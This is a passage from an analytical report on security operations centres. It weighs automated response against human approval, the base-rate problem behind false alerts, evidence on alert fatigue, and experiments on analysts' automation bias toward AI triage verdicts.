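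Supporters of automatic action also worry that organisations without numbers on impact will label everything uncertain as high-impact. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* deliberately biases its weights towards escalation when the evidence is uncertain. At night, an escalated action may be delayed because nobody is on duty to approve it.

Critics who want humans to make these decisions can object that *C* usually includes only the organisation's own losses. A hospital that isolates a computer by mistake may delay a patient's treatment, and many people would refuse to offset that harm against money saved elsewhere. These critics could still use the rule for office laptops, but would require human approval for some actions whatever the threshold.

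### Authority that widens

A team that starts with laptops may let the software act on more and more systems without deciding to abandon its original limits. Mohsin and colleagues describe a malware detector that only monitors at first and takes an active role once its accuracy is confirmed. A thousand correct laptop isolations are a good reason to trust the software's estimate of *p* for similar cases, but they don't reduce *C* and are almost no evidence that the software should be allowed to stop the plant.

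According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, an agent that only advises mostly wastes time when it fails, while one that can act may make unsafe changes that staff are slow to reverse. The survey proposes that greater autonomy needs stricter limits, evidence requirements and triggers for reversing a change, but it presents this as a qualitative design rule, not a measured result.

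The limits can also become outdated even if the software doesn't change. If the warehouse starts using an ordinary laptop to print its shipping labels, isolating that laptop may stop deliveries, but the software will still classify it as a low-impact machine. D3 Security recommends tracking how often analysts override the software and adjusting its authority accordingly. However, a low override rate may mean either that the software is accurate or that analysts have stopped checking.

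One remedy would be to make each permission expire unless someone renews it after reviewing recent mistakes and changes to the systems it covers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* proposes a register of the harm each agent could do, which that person could compare with the agent's current permissions. As a simpler check, Slankamenac suggests asking before deployment whether the organisation can say which systems the agent can reach and where it has to stop.

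## How alert volume and false alarms affect analysts

People who want analysts to approve a machine's actions assume that analysts have time to read the evidence and will judge it well. Critics argue that analysts get too many alerts, most of them false, and become slow or careless as a result. There is good evidence that most alerts are false or trivial and that many go unread. The evidence is much weaker on whether analysts judge the alerts they do read less well because of all the others.

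### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's systems record 1,000,000 events in a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Its precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) is therefore about 1%.

In general, if a share *b* of events is malicious, and the detector flags a share *s* of malicious events and a share *f* of harmless ones:

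precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would leave the precision at about 1%. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag only one harmless event in 100,000, instead of one in 1,000.

In intrusion detection, the base-rate fallacy is to judge an alert by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare attacks are. Stefan Axelsson discussed it in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) summarises his argument that detectors have to be extraordinarily accurate because attacks make up a tiny share of traffic. It also cites research from 2000 and 2003 that put false alarms above 90% for typical intrusion detection systems, and as high as 99% for many.

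Treating each event as separate makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An intruder usually causes several events, and the SOC may need to notice only one of them. A SIEM can also require a combination of signals before it raises an alert, such as the Rotterdam clerk's foreign login followed by a new forwarding rule. If each signal appeared in 0.1% of harmless sessions and the two were independent, both would appear in only one harmless session in a million. The true rate is probably higher, because someone who is travelling may well want mail forwarded. The combination should still produce far fewer false alerts than either signal alone, although it would miss an intruder who only reads mail.

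### What analysts mean by a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. The figure in the title comes from one interview, in which a lead analyst at a SOC for hire said that 99% of its alarms were false positives but that analysts still had to look at them. Nobody checked this against the SOC's logs. One survey respondent estimated that 1 in every 100 alerts investigated was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in every 200.

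The researchers concluded that most of the alarms behind the 99% weren't mistakes by the tool. Some interviewees distinguished a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security happened, from a "benign trigger", where the tool correctly detected what it was set up to detect but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. One SOC got a huge number of alerts about outdated versions of Java. The alerts were accurate, but many of its customers knew they were running old versions. Another customer apparently sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an attack alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use.

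A better detector could learn to ignore the furniture, but it couldn't do much about the Java alerts, or about a clerk who has permission to work from Brazil, unless someone recorded the exception. At one SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 said that most intrusion detection systems raised an overwhelming number of alerts. But only six agreed that these systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed. Eighteen thought that detection and initial analysis needed a person. These opinions may not be typical, because the researchers recruited through senior contacts and five of the seven SOCs they visited were British.

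An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Definitions may explain some of the disagreement, because an analyst who counts only the tool's mistakes will report far fewer false positives than one who counts every alert that turned out not to be a threat. Analysts also add to the problem. Interviewees at SOCs for hire told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts pass many doubtful alarms to customers because they fear looking incompetent or being fined if they miss something.

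### An experiment with two false-alarm rates

A 2023 experiment tested how false alarms affect analysts' decisions, with 52 volunteers at a US university playing junior analysts. Each reviewed 50 "impossible travel" alerts, which flag someone logging in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Participants had a guide with travel times and warning signs, and decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the alerts were, and discarded the answers of one person who failed an attention check.

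| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| True and false alerts | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of true alerts escalated | Median 83%, mean 78% | Median 86%, mean 69% |
| Precision of escalations | Median 80%, mean 80% | Median 33%, mean 42% |
| Time for the whole task | Median 13.4 minutes | Median 18.8 minutes |
| Share of decisions that were correct | Mean 75% | Mean 76% |

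Precision would have fallen even if false alarms did not harm judgement, because the second group had far fewer true alerts to find.

The group averages allow a rough estimate of how much precision falls when fewer alerts are true. In the 50% group, participants escalated 78% of the 25 true alerts, or 19.5. Their precision was 80%, so they escalated about 24.4 alerts altogether, including 4.9 of the 25 harmless ones, a wrong-escalation rate of about 20%. At the same rates, participants reviewing the other group's alerts would have escalated about 5.5 of the 7 true ones and 8.4 of the 43 harmless ones. Their precision would have been 39%, close to the second group's actual mean of 42% and median of 33%.

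So poorer judgement may not explain any of the fall in precision. The estimate is rough because averages of individual scores don't combine exactly. Calculating from the share of correct decisions instead gives a wrong-escalation rate of 28% and a predicted precision of 31%, which leads to the same conclusion. The averages don't support the paper's suggestion that the 50% group had become better at recognising harmless alerts. The researchers published their data, so someone could do a more exact calculation for each participant.

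The extra escalations still take time, whatever their cause. If analysts as skilled as the 50% group reviewed the 1,010 alerts from the million-event example, they would escalate about 8 true alerts and nearly 200 false ones. About 4% of the cases that reached a senior analyst would be real. This workload would be heavy even without any decline in anyone's judgement.

The 86% group may also have taken longer because more of its alerts were false. Participants averaged 15.6 seconds per alert in the 50% group and 21.4 seconds in the 86% group. If everyone took about 7.5 seconds on a true alert and 24 on a false one, the groups would have roughly these averages without anyone slowing down. The paper notes that it didn't compare the times for true and false alerts. It suggests another explanation, that people who saw few true alerts took longer to learn what one looked like.

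For security, the most important result is the share of true alerts that participants caught. The groups didn't differ by a statistically significant amount, but this is only weak evidence that detection didn't decline. Each person in the group with 86% false alarms saw just seven true alerts, so one miss lowered their score by 14 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate decline. Overall accuracy doesn't measure detection, because someone in that group who dismissed every alert would have been 86% correct and missed every attack.

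Two earlier experiments cited in the paper give more reason for concern. In a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, participants trained on alerts that were either 52% or 12% threats, then judged a test set that was 32% threats. Those who had trained with more threats caught more threats in the test and raised fewer false alarms. Since both groups were tested on the same share of threats, the arithmetic behind the fall in precision can't explain this difference. In 2018, Sawyer and Hancock found that rarity made people worse at spotting malicious emails, but only when 99% of emails were harmless. A SOC with 1% precision would be in that range, but the 2023 experiment did not test threats nearly that rare.

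### Real alerts in a working SOC

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts on six cases from their own SOC in German-speaking Europe. The analysts had their usual tools and half an hour for all six cases. They had to say whether each case was a true or false alarm and explain why in their own words.

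They gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72 (83%), compared with about half expected from guessing. Two of the cases were real attacks, which security software had already blocked. Of the 24 verdicts on these, 19 were right, four were wrong and one was missing.

Their explanations were much worse, with valid reasons for only 22 of the 60 correct verdicts. In a case of harmless traffic from software developers, 11 analysts got the verdict right but only one explained it properly. The researchers think the analysts relied largely on intuition, though they accept that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Either way, this is a problem for the argument that a person should decide so that someone can answer for the decision. An analyst who can't say why an alert was harmless will struggle to convince a customer or regulator that closing it was justified.

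Analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the SOC's list of equipment. One case included more than 31,000 log entries, and participants weren't sure which ones mattered. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is how tools present the data, not how much of it there is. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of data or the number of alerts, so their study can't separate the two effects. The paper lists the case with 31,000 entries as a false positive because the traffic came from a routine Windows connection check, but a footnote calls it a true alarm because that machine should never have sent such traffic.

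Moosmann and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts gave 36 correct verdicts out of 40 and took a median of ten minutes per alert while thinking aloud. Analysts who have only a few alerts and several minutes for each therefore seem to be right 80% to 90% of the time. Neither trial shows how accurate the same analysts would be after about 200 alerts on a night shift.

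### What the surveys count

Most figures for the number of alerts come from surveys, many of which companies commissioned to promote products that reduce the workload. CIO Dive reports that Crogl, which sells AI agents for security work, commissioned the Ponemon Institute to run the survey in *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (Crogl, 2026). Techzine covers a survey by Vectra AI, which makes detection software. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* reports the company's own survey, and Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) gives its sample size. AppSec Adventures' blog post *The State of AI in the SOC 2025* (2025) summarises another survey without saying who paid for it.

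| Survey | Who answered | Alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon for Crogl | 649 IT and security practitioners in North America | Mean of 4,330 | 63% |
| Vectra AI, in Techzine | 1,450 security professionals | 3,832 in 2024, 2,992 in 2025 | 63% |
| Survey in AppSec Adventures | 282 security leaders, mostly in the US | Average of 960, over 3,000 at large enterprises | 40% |
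| Prophet Security | 250 security professionals | Mean near 1,000, median about 100 | Mean of 28%, median of 22% |

Prophet Security's two figures for daily alerts explain much of the variation. If nine organisations get 100 alerts a day and one gets 9,100, the mean is 1,000 but the median is 100. A survey that includes a few more very large organisations can therefore report a much higher mean. The median is more useful when planning for an ordinary SOC.

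Respondents may also be counting different things. Alahmadi and colleagues told their survey respondents to call the output of individual security tools "alerts" and the output of a SIEM "alarms". Even with that distinction, 45% of respondents reported fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large enterprises reported more than 100,000. An organisation that counts alerts before its SIEM combines them will report far more than one that counts only those that reach an analyst.

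The shares of uninvestigated alerts have similar problems. Crogl's press release says that 37% of alerts are "detected and investigated", an odd phrase because a tool has already detected something before it raises an alert. Some respondents may have been estimating how many threats they catch. Organisations might also differ on whether an alert that software closed automatically counts as investigated or ignored.

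The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, runs an annual survey that asks more about how SOCs work than about the number of alerts. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) was sponsored by the security company Elastic and drew responses from 57 countries. Dropzone AI reports 457 respondents in *Download the 2025 SANS SOC Survey Report*. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) had 444 respondents, and the most common role among them was SOC analyst, according to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*.

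The 2025 SANS survey is the supposed source of Fuchs's estimate that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated and of a claim that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep pace. Neither figure appears in Crowley's published report on the survey, which also gives no daily alert count. The figures may come from another survey or from unpublished answers, but they are poor evidence until someone identifies the source. A company that sells AI for SOCs sponsored Fuchs's paper.

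In the 2026 SANS survey, practitioners most often chose a lack of skilled staff (14%) as the biggest barrier to using their SOC fully. The executives' version of the question also offered "too many alerts that we can't look into". If practitioners chose from the same list, no more than 14% of them can have picked that answer. But Lemon (2025), in *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey*, calls false positives the leading operational burden. The results are compatible, since a team with too few skilled people will also have more alerts than it can handle. They also show how much a problem's ranking depends on which other problems a survey lists.

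### Workload, burnout and lost accuracy

People use "alert fatigue" to mean that analysts have too much to do, that the work exhausts them, or that they judge alerts less accurately. These problems can occur separately, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The evidence for excessive workload is the strongest. Every survey in the table found that a substantial share of alerts went uninvestigated, though the exact shares are doubtful. The cause is a lack of time rather than poor judgement, because analysts never opened these alerts. This supports hiring more analysts or letting software investigate, and it is a reason to worry about approval steps that add requests to the same queue. Some teams cut the workload more crudely by turning off detection rules, which removes any true alerts along with the false ones. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents had done this or might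 do so.

Prophet Security also found that 60% of respondents had ignored or never investigated an alert that later proved material, meaning it put customer data at risk or threatened to disrupt the business. This is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how often an ignored alert matters. An organisation that got 100 alerts a day and left 22% of them unread would ignore about 8,000 a year, and its respondent would answer yes even if only one of them proved material.

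Burnout is harder to attribute to alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues warn that the tedium of checking alarms can burn analysts out and eventually make them stop reacting, but they didn't measure either effect. They cite earlier fieldwork by Sundaramurthy and colleagues, which explained burnout mainly by how SOCs are managed, including how they assess analysts. If a SOC rewards analysts for the number of tickets they close, cutting false alarms may simply lead it to expect more closures.

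The SANS surveys also suggest that management affects whether staff stay. In 2025, 62% of respondents said their organisation wasn't doing enough to keep good staff. In 2026, 26% named meaningful work as the best way to keep people, 24% named career progression and 14% named money. Fewer false alarms might make the work more meaningful, but the surveys didn't cover that, and people can want to leave without being burnt out. In the 2023 experiment, participants who saw more false alarms didn't report significantly higher workload or frustration, but the task took less than 20 minutes, so it can't show the effects of months of such work.

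Burnout could make a SOC less accurate, even if no analyst becomes careless, by causing experienced analysts to leave. Interviewees in the Oxford study said that judging an alarm depends on knowing the network and how people normally use it, which takes time to learn. New analysts have to learn this from scratch.

Little direct evidence shows that a high volume of alerts makes analysts misjudge attacks. In one well-known example, the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target, a new detection tool detected the malware and raised an alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. Alert fatigue could explain the team's inaction, but so could a poor handover or confusion about who was responsible. The tool could also have deleted the malware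 automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. The case therefore gives some support both to reducing false alarms and to letting software act first.

Most SOCs probably can't tell whether their analysts perform worse under pressure. In the 2026 SANS survey, the measure SOCs reported most often was the number of incidents handled, which 70% used. Crowley points out that this count shows how busy a SOC is but not whether it caught the right threats.

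### How to test analysts over whole shifts

A SOC could measure how alert volume and false alarms affect analysts by planting realistic test alerts among the real ones and recording what analysts do with them. Kersten and colleagues have shown that researchers can run planted attacks through a commercial SOC. Researchers would have to cover whole shifts, including nights, and log when the analyst opened each alert, what evidence they checked, what they decided and how many alerts they had handled beforehand. They could then randomly assign some shifts a normal queue and others a queue without the known benign triggers.

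Analysts shouldn't know which alerts are tests, but someone outside the team must know, so that nobody shuts down a real server in response to a test. Test alerts also have to be rare. If an analyst normally sees one real attack per shift, adding ten test alerts would make attacks seem far more common than usual and could hide the effect that Sawyer and Hancock found.

This makes the study slow but feasible. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 250 planted attacks under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 85% to 75%. At two per shift, the 500 attacks would take 250 analyst shifts, or 25 working days for a SOC with ten analysts on duty each day. The study would take longer in practice because decisions by the same analyst tend to resemble each other. Researchers could also plant harmless test alerts to measure how often analysts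 wrongly escalate them. They should report that rate separately from precision, because precision also falls when true alerts become rarer.

If analysts caught about as many planted attacks late in a busy shift as early in a quiet one, the main problem would be unopened alerts, and approval steps could work in any SOC with enough staff. If the catch rate fell sharply after, for example, 60 alerts, extra staff would help only if each analyst handled fewer alerts, and managers would have good reason to limit each person's approvals per night.

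## Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Even with plenty of time and few cases, an analyst adds protection only by noticing when the software is wrong. The software's verdict is usually on the screen before the analyst looks at anything else. Supporters of human approval expect the analyst to check it anyway, while critics expect the analyst to accept it. The best experiment on this, a Microsoft trial with professional analysts, partly supports both views. Analysts who saw a wrong all-clear were far more likely to miss a phishing email than analysts who saw no verdict, but they still caught about half of these errors.

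### Bad advice and silence

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. If an AI agent wrongly reports that the Rotterdam clerk's login from Brazil is holiday travel and the analyst closes the alert, that is an error of commission, even though the result is a missed attack. If the agent's summary leaves out the forwarding rule and the analyst never looks for one, that is an error of omission.

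Complacency is a related problem, but it concerns attention more than decisions. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, describes it as poor monitoring of an automated system, typically when other tasks compete for attention. The review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. An analyst who approves a lockout without opening the logs is complacent, even if the lockout was right. If the analyst reads the logs, sees the forwarding rule and still accepts the agent's "holiday travel" verdict, the problem is bias, not complacency. More time per case might help a complacent analyst, but probably not a biased one.

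Much of the early evidence comes from aviation and medicine. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who use automated systems in aviation and similar monitoring work both act on the system's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. There is similar evidence for AI in medical diagnosis, though the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

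### How experiments measure automation bias

To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, researchers usually choose cases whose correct answers they know, attach wrong advice to some of them, and compare people who see the advice with people who judge the same cases alone. The comparison matters because people misjudge some cases even without advice. If 40% of analysts misjudge an email after bad advice and 35% misjudge it with no advice, the advice explains only five percentage points of the error rate.

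The planted advice also has to be believable, because obviously absurd advice would make people look more careful than they are. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) used one chatbot trained to give good security advice and another trained to give bad advice with invented reasons, such as that modern practice no longer requires long passwords.

Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts only easy cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, so every case gives the participant a chance to make the error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first without the AI and then with it. In 38 of 560 assessments with the AI, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.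 But the 560 include cases in which the AI was right, so the rate must be higher among cases in which it was wrong. Good advice led the experts to correct another 29 judgements, so their changes of mind introduced slightly more errors than they removed.

The choice of participants matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the others paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts doing familiar work did show bias, it was much weaker. If this pattern held in security, professional analysts would probably resist bad advice fairly well.

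### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested 167 professional analysts on a task from their own field. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial, but the analysts came from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. They earned more for being fast and accurate, with four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless one.

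The agent had judged all 93 emails in the original sample correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes. To make a false all-clear, he changed the verdict on a phishing email to "not malicious" and attached a generic explanation that suited its content. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 email the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one false all-clear and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict.

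One group of 56 analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono told them that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. A control group of 52 saw no sign of the AI.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and were wrong | Control analysts who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | 54% | 48% |
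| "Not malicious", correctly | 14% | 35% |
| "Malicious", correctly | 12% | 18% |

The false all-clears had a large effect. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw one missed the phishing email, compared with 9 of the 52 in the control group. A rough calculation from these numbers puts the true increase between 12 and 46 percentage points. The analysts were professionals paid to do a familiar task, and they knew the agent made mistakes.

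False "malicious" verdicts made little difference, because these emails also fooled about half of the control group. Bono concludes that analysts didn't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But more than half of the analysts who saw a wrong one confirmed it, and with so few cases the true effect could be anything from a 13-point improvement to a 25-point deterioration. The better evidence for Bono's conclusion is that analysts with the AI spent longer than the control group on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but only minutes fit its totals for the whole queue.) They spent less time on harmless emails, 1.8 minutes compared with 2.4, which could be a sign of complacency, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

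The verdict may not explain the whole effect. The control group saw its emails in random order, while the other group saw the five marked "malicious" first, then 20 marked "not malicious". Someone who has just read a dozen harmless emails may expect the next one to be harmless too. A third group of 59 analysts got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an AI was involved. Their results could separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report how often they missed the planted errors.

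It is also debatable whether the analysts were irrational. Control analysts recognised 83% of the phishing emails that were wrongly marked safe for the other group, but they also flagged 35% of the harmless emails. If an analyst with this record suspects an email that the agent has cleared, and 5% of such emails are malicious, the chance that this one is malicious is only about 11%. An analyst who ignored the suspicion would be right eight times out of nine and would earn more points. Flagging the email makes sense only if missing an attack does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm.

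In a real SOC, missing an attack may well do that much more harm. An organisation that judges analysts on speed and overall accuracy could therefore be encouraging the deference it wants approval steps to prevent. The calculation also treats suspicion as all or nothing, but an analyst with clear proof of phishing should flag the email whatever the agent's track record.

### Other evidence from security work

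Few other studies have measured how analysts respond to wrong AI advice. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) says there is little evidence on how signals such as confidence scores affect analysts' decisions. Much of the published research offers advice on system design or reports analysts' opinions.

*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) proposes four ways to limit automation bias: choosing which tasks to automate, choosing which processes to automate, appraising the automation's performance and training analysts to use it. The study doesn't measure whether they work. In a separate scoping review, the same researchers screened 599 articles on automation in SOCs and kept fewer than 50. That review is a useful guide to the literature on bias and complacency, but it doesn't include a behavioural test.

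Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed participants in a simulated SOC as they judged a series of alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Software recorded their decisions, response times and disagreements with the tool. Some participants checked its recommendations less and less before accepting them. Others, who saw a misleading recommendation early on, kept overriding the tool even after it became more accurate. Participants also accepted recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive.

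These findings are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The paper gives no sample size or statistical tests, and not all participants were SOC analysts. Everyone reportedly saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met an early error. Perhaps only some noticed it. In that case, the people who kept overriding the tool may have been more careful from the start, and the early error may not have changed their behaviour.

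*It is Not Yet Another Tool* reports a more encouraging observation from a working SOC, where analysts treated their AI assistant's reports with suspicion until screenshots let them confirm what it had looked up. The paper notes that the SOC hadn't officially approved the assistant, so analysts used it at their own risk and had good reason to be careful. They might have checked less if managers had approved it.

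Experiments with people in related jobs mostly suggest the opposite. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated method that is no longer secure. The 76 participants relied too much on ChatGPT despite warnings. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with a language model did better on routine tasks such as spotting phishing. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against advanced attackers, they sometimes followed its wrong suggestions. This is worrying for a SOC, because hard cases most need a second opinion.

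These studies provide little evidence about errors of omission. In Bono's trial, for example, the agent gave a verdict on every email. Nobody tested what happens when an agent writes an accurate summary but leaves out the one log entry that matters. An analyst who reads only that summary would see no error to correct.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but wrongly overturns 2% of its correct verdicts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, the AI gets 950 right and 50 wrong. The reviewer corrects 15 of the wrong verdicts but overturns 19 of the right ones, which leaves 946 correct. The AI and the reviewer together are therefore 94.6% accurate, slightly worse than the AI alone.

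In general, if the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its correct verdicts:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review improves accuracy only if *c*/*o* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong verdict as a correct one. The reviewer in the example is only 15 times as likely, so their review lowers accuracy. If the AI improved to 99%, the required ratio would rise to 99, and a reviewer who used to improve accuracy could start to lower it while being just as careful as before.

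The analysts in the Microsoft trial were much further from the required ratio. They overturned 54% of the incorrect "not malicious" verdicts and 14% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 4. Since 95% of these verdicts were correct before review, review reduced their accuracy to about 84%. Of the "malicious" verdicts, 80% were correct before review and just under 80% afterwards.

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, though, and in security they are rarely equally bad. Suppose all 1,000 verdicts in the first example say that an alert is harmless. The reviewer then finds 15 missed intrusions and reopens 19 harmless alerts. If a missed intrusion costs €10,000, a needless investigation €50 and each review €10, catching the intrusions saves €150,000, while the reviews and needless investigations cost €10,950. Review is well worth the money in this case, even though it lowers accuracy.

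The same reviewer could do harm when approving lockouts. Suppose all 1,000 verdicts now say that an intruder has taken over an account. The reviewer prevents 15 mistaken lockouts but rejects 19 correct ones. If a mistaken lockout costs €400 and leaving an intruder in an account costs €10,000, the reviewer saves €6,000 and loses €190,000. Review would save money only if a mistaken lockout cost at least 1.3 times as much as leaving an intruder in an account, before counting the reviewer's time. That might be true of an account that runs a hospital system, but it is unlikely for most office accounts.

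Usually, software closes alerts by itself but needs human approval to contain attacks. With these numbers, an organisation would do better to do the reverse, with people checking the closures and the software carrying out lockouts without approval. This result depends on how often reviewers reject correct proposals, so an organisation whose analysts almost never do so could still benefit from requiring approval for lockouts.

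By contrast, Bono argues that Microsoft's agent is right to close the emails it considers harmless without showing them to analysts, because analysts mostly agree with its all-clears anyway. But the analysts in the trial caught more than half of the false all-clears. If five of 100 all-clears were false, analysts would find about 2.7 phishing emails and wrongly flag about 13 harmless ones. Reviewing all 100 at 1.8 minutes each would take roughly an hour per phishing email found. Only some organisations would consider that worthwhile. If the agent made as few mistakes as it did on the original 93 emails, analysts would have almost nothing to find.

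### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation should help a reviewer notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with working out the answer alone. For the clerk's alert, an analyst could check a link to the forwarding rule in seconds, whereas a paragraph about "behaviour consistent with business travel" gives them nothing specific to look up.

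Analysts' views on explanations support this concern. For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One reasoned that extra information that was only 60% accurate would still save time 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when to doubt it. These are opinions, but they suggest that many reviewers would accept a wrong explanation if it was well written, like those that came with the false all-clears in Bono's trial.

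In one live security team, explanations of the AI's verdicts made no difference because analysts hardly used them. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with 11 analysts who dealt with suspicious files. A new tool ranked the features of each file that had most influenced the AI's verdict. The researchers logged the analysts' decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no improvement in accuracy. The explanations were in a different program from the one where analysts did most of their work.

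Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, reports better results. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 alerts, with four kinds of explanation:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 |
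| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 |

The results suggest that a confidence score is more useful with reasons attached. They don't show that either helps people catch the AI's mistakes, because nobody judged alerts without an explanation and the paper doesn't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was usually right, a more persuasive display would raise accuracy just by getting more people to agree with the AI. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who works at the security software company Palo Alto Networks, describes the design advice as preliminary because the sample was small.

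There is little other evidence that confidence scores help. Malamas and Koutras found that participants moved towards automatic acceptance faster when the tool's stated confidence was often high. In the Microsoft trial, nearly half the analysts followed a false all-clear even though they knew the agent's overall accuracy. A score for each case could work better if it were low when the AI was likely to be wrong, but the AI's confident mistakes would still come with high scores.

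Both remedies also take time. The University at Buffalo School of Management's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* reports on 32 interviews in which security professionals described a new kind of strain from interpreting explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails.

### Deciding first, seeded errors and training

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's decision has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, though the participants were not SOC analysts. Deciding first forces the reviewer to look at the evidence and makes any disagreement visible, but the reviewer may still abandon a correct judgement. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones.

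The control group in the Microsoft trial, which never saw the AI's verdict, gives some idea of how well independent judgement would work. If the AI cleared 100 emails and five were phishing, analysts judging independently would find about 4.2 of the five instead of 2.7, but they would wrongly flag about 33 harmless emails instead of 13. That is about 14 extra false alarms for each extra phishing email found. Seeing the AI's verdict afterwards might help analysts drop some of those false alarms. Even so, independent judgement looks more suitable for a random sample of closed alerts, or for a few high-stakes decisions, than for the whole queue.

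Seeding errors means inserting wrong verdicts to see whether reviewers catch them. Bono used seeded errors to measure reliance, but none of the SOC studies tested whether regular seeding makes analysts more careful. Managers could at least use it to measure how well their reviewers catch errors. If an analyst met five seeded errors per shift for 20 shifts, the SOC could estimate that person's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The SOC would also have to track how often the analyst overturned correct verdicts, because someone who expects seeded errors may start rejecting verdicts that are right.

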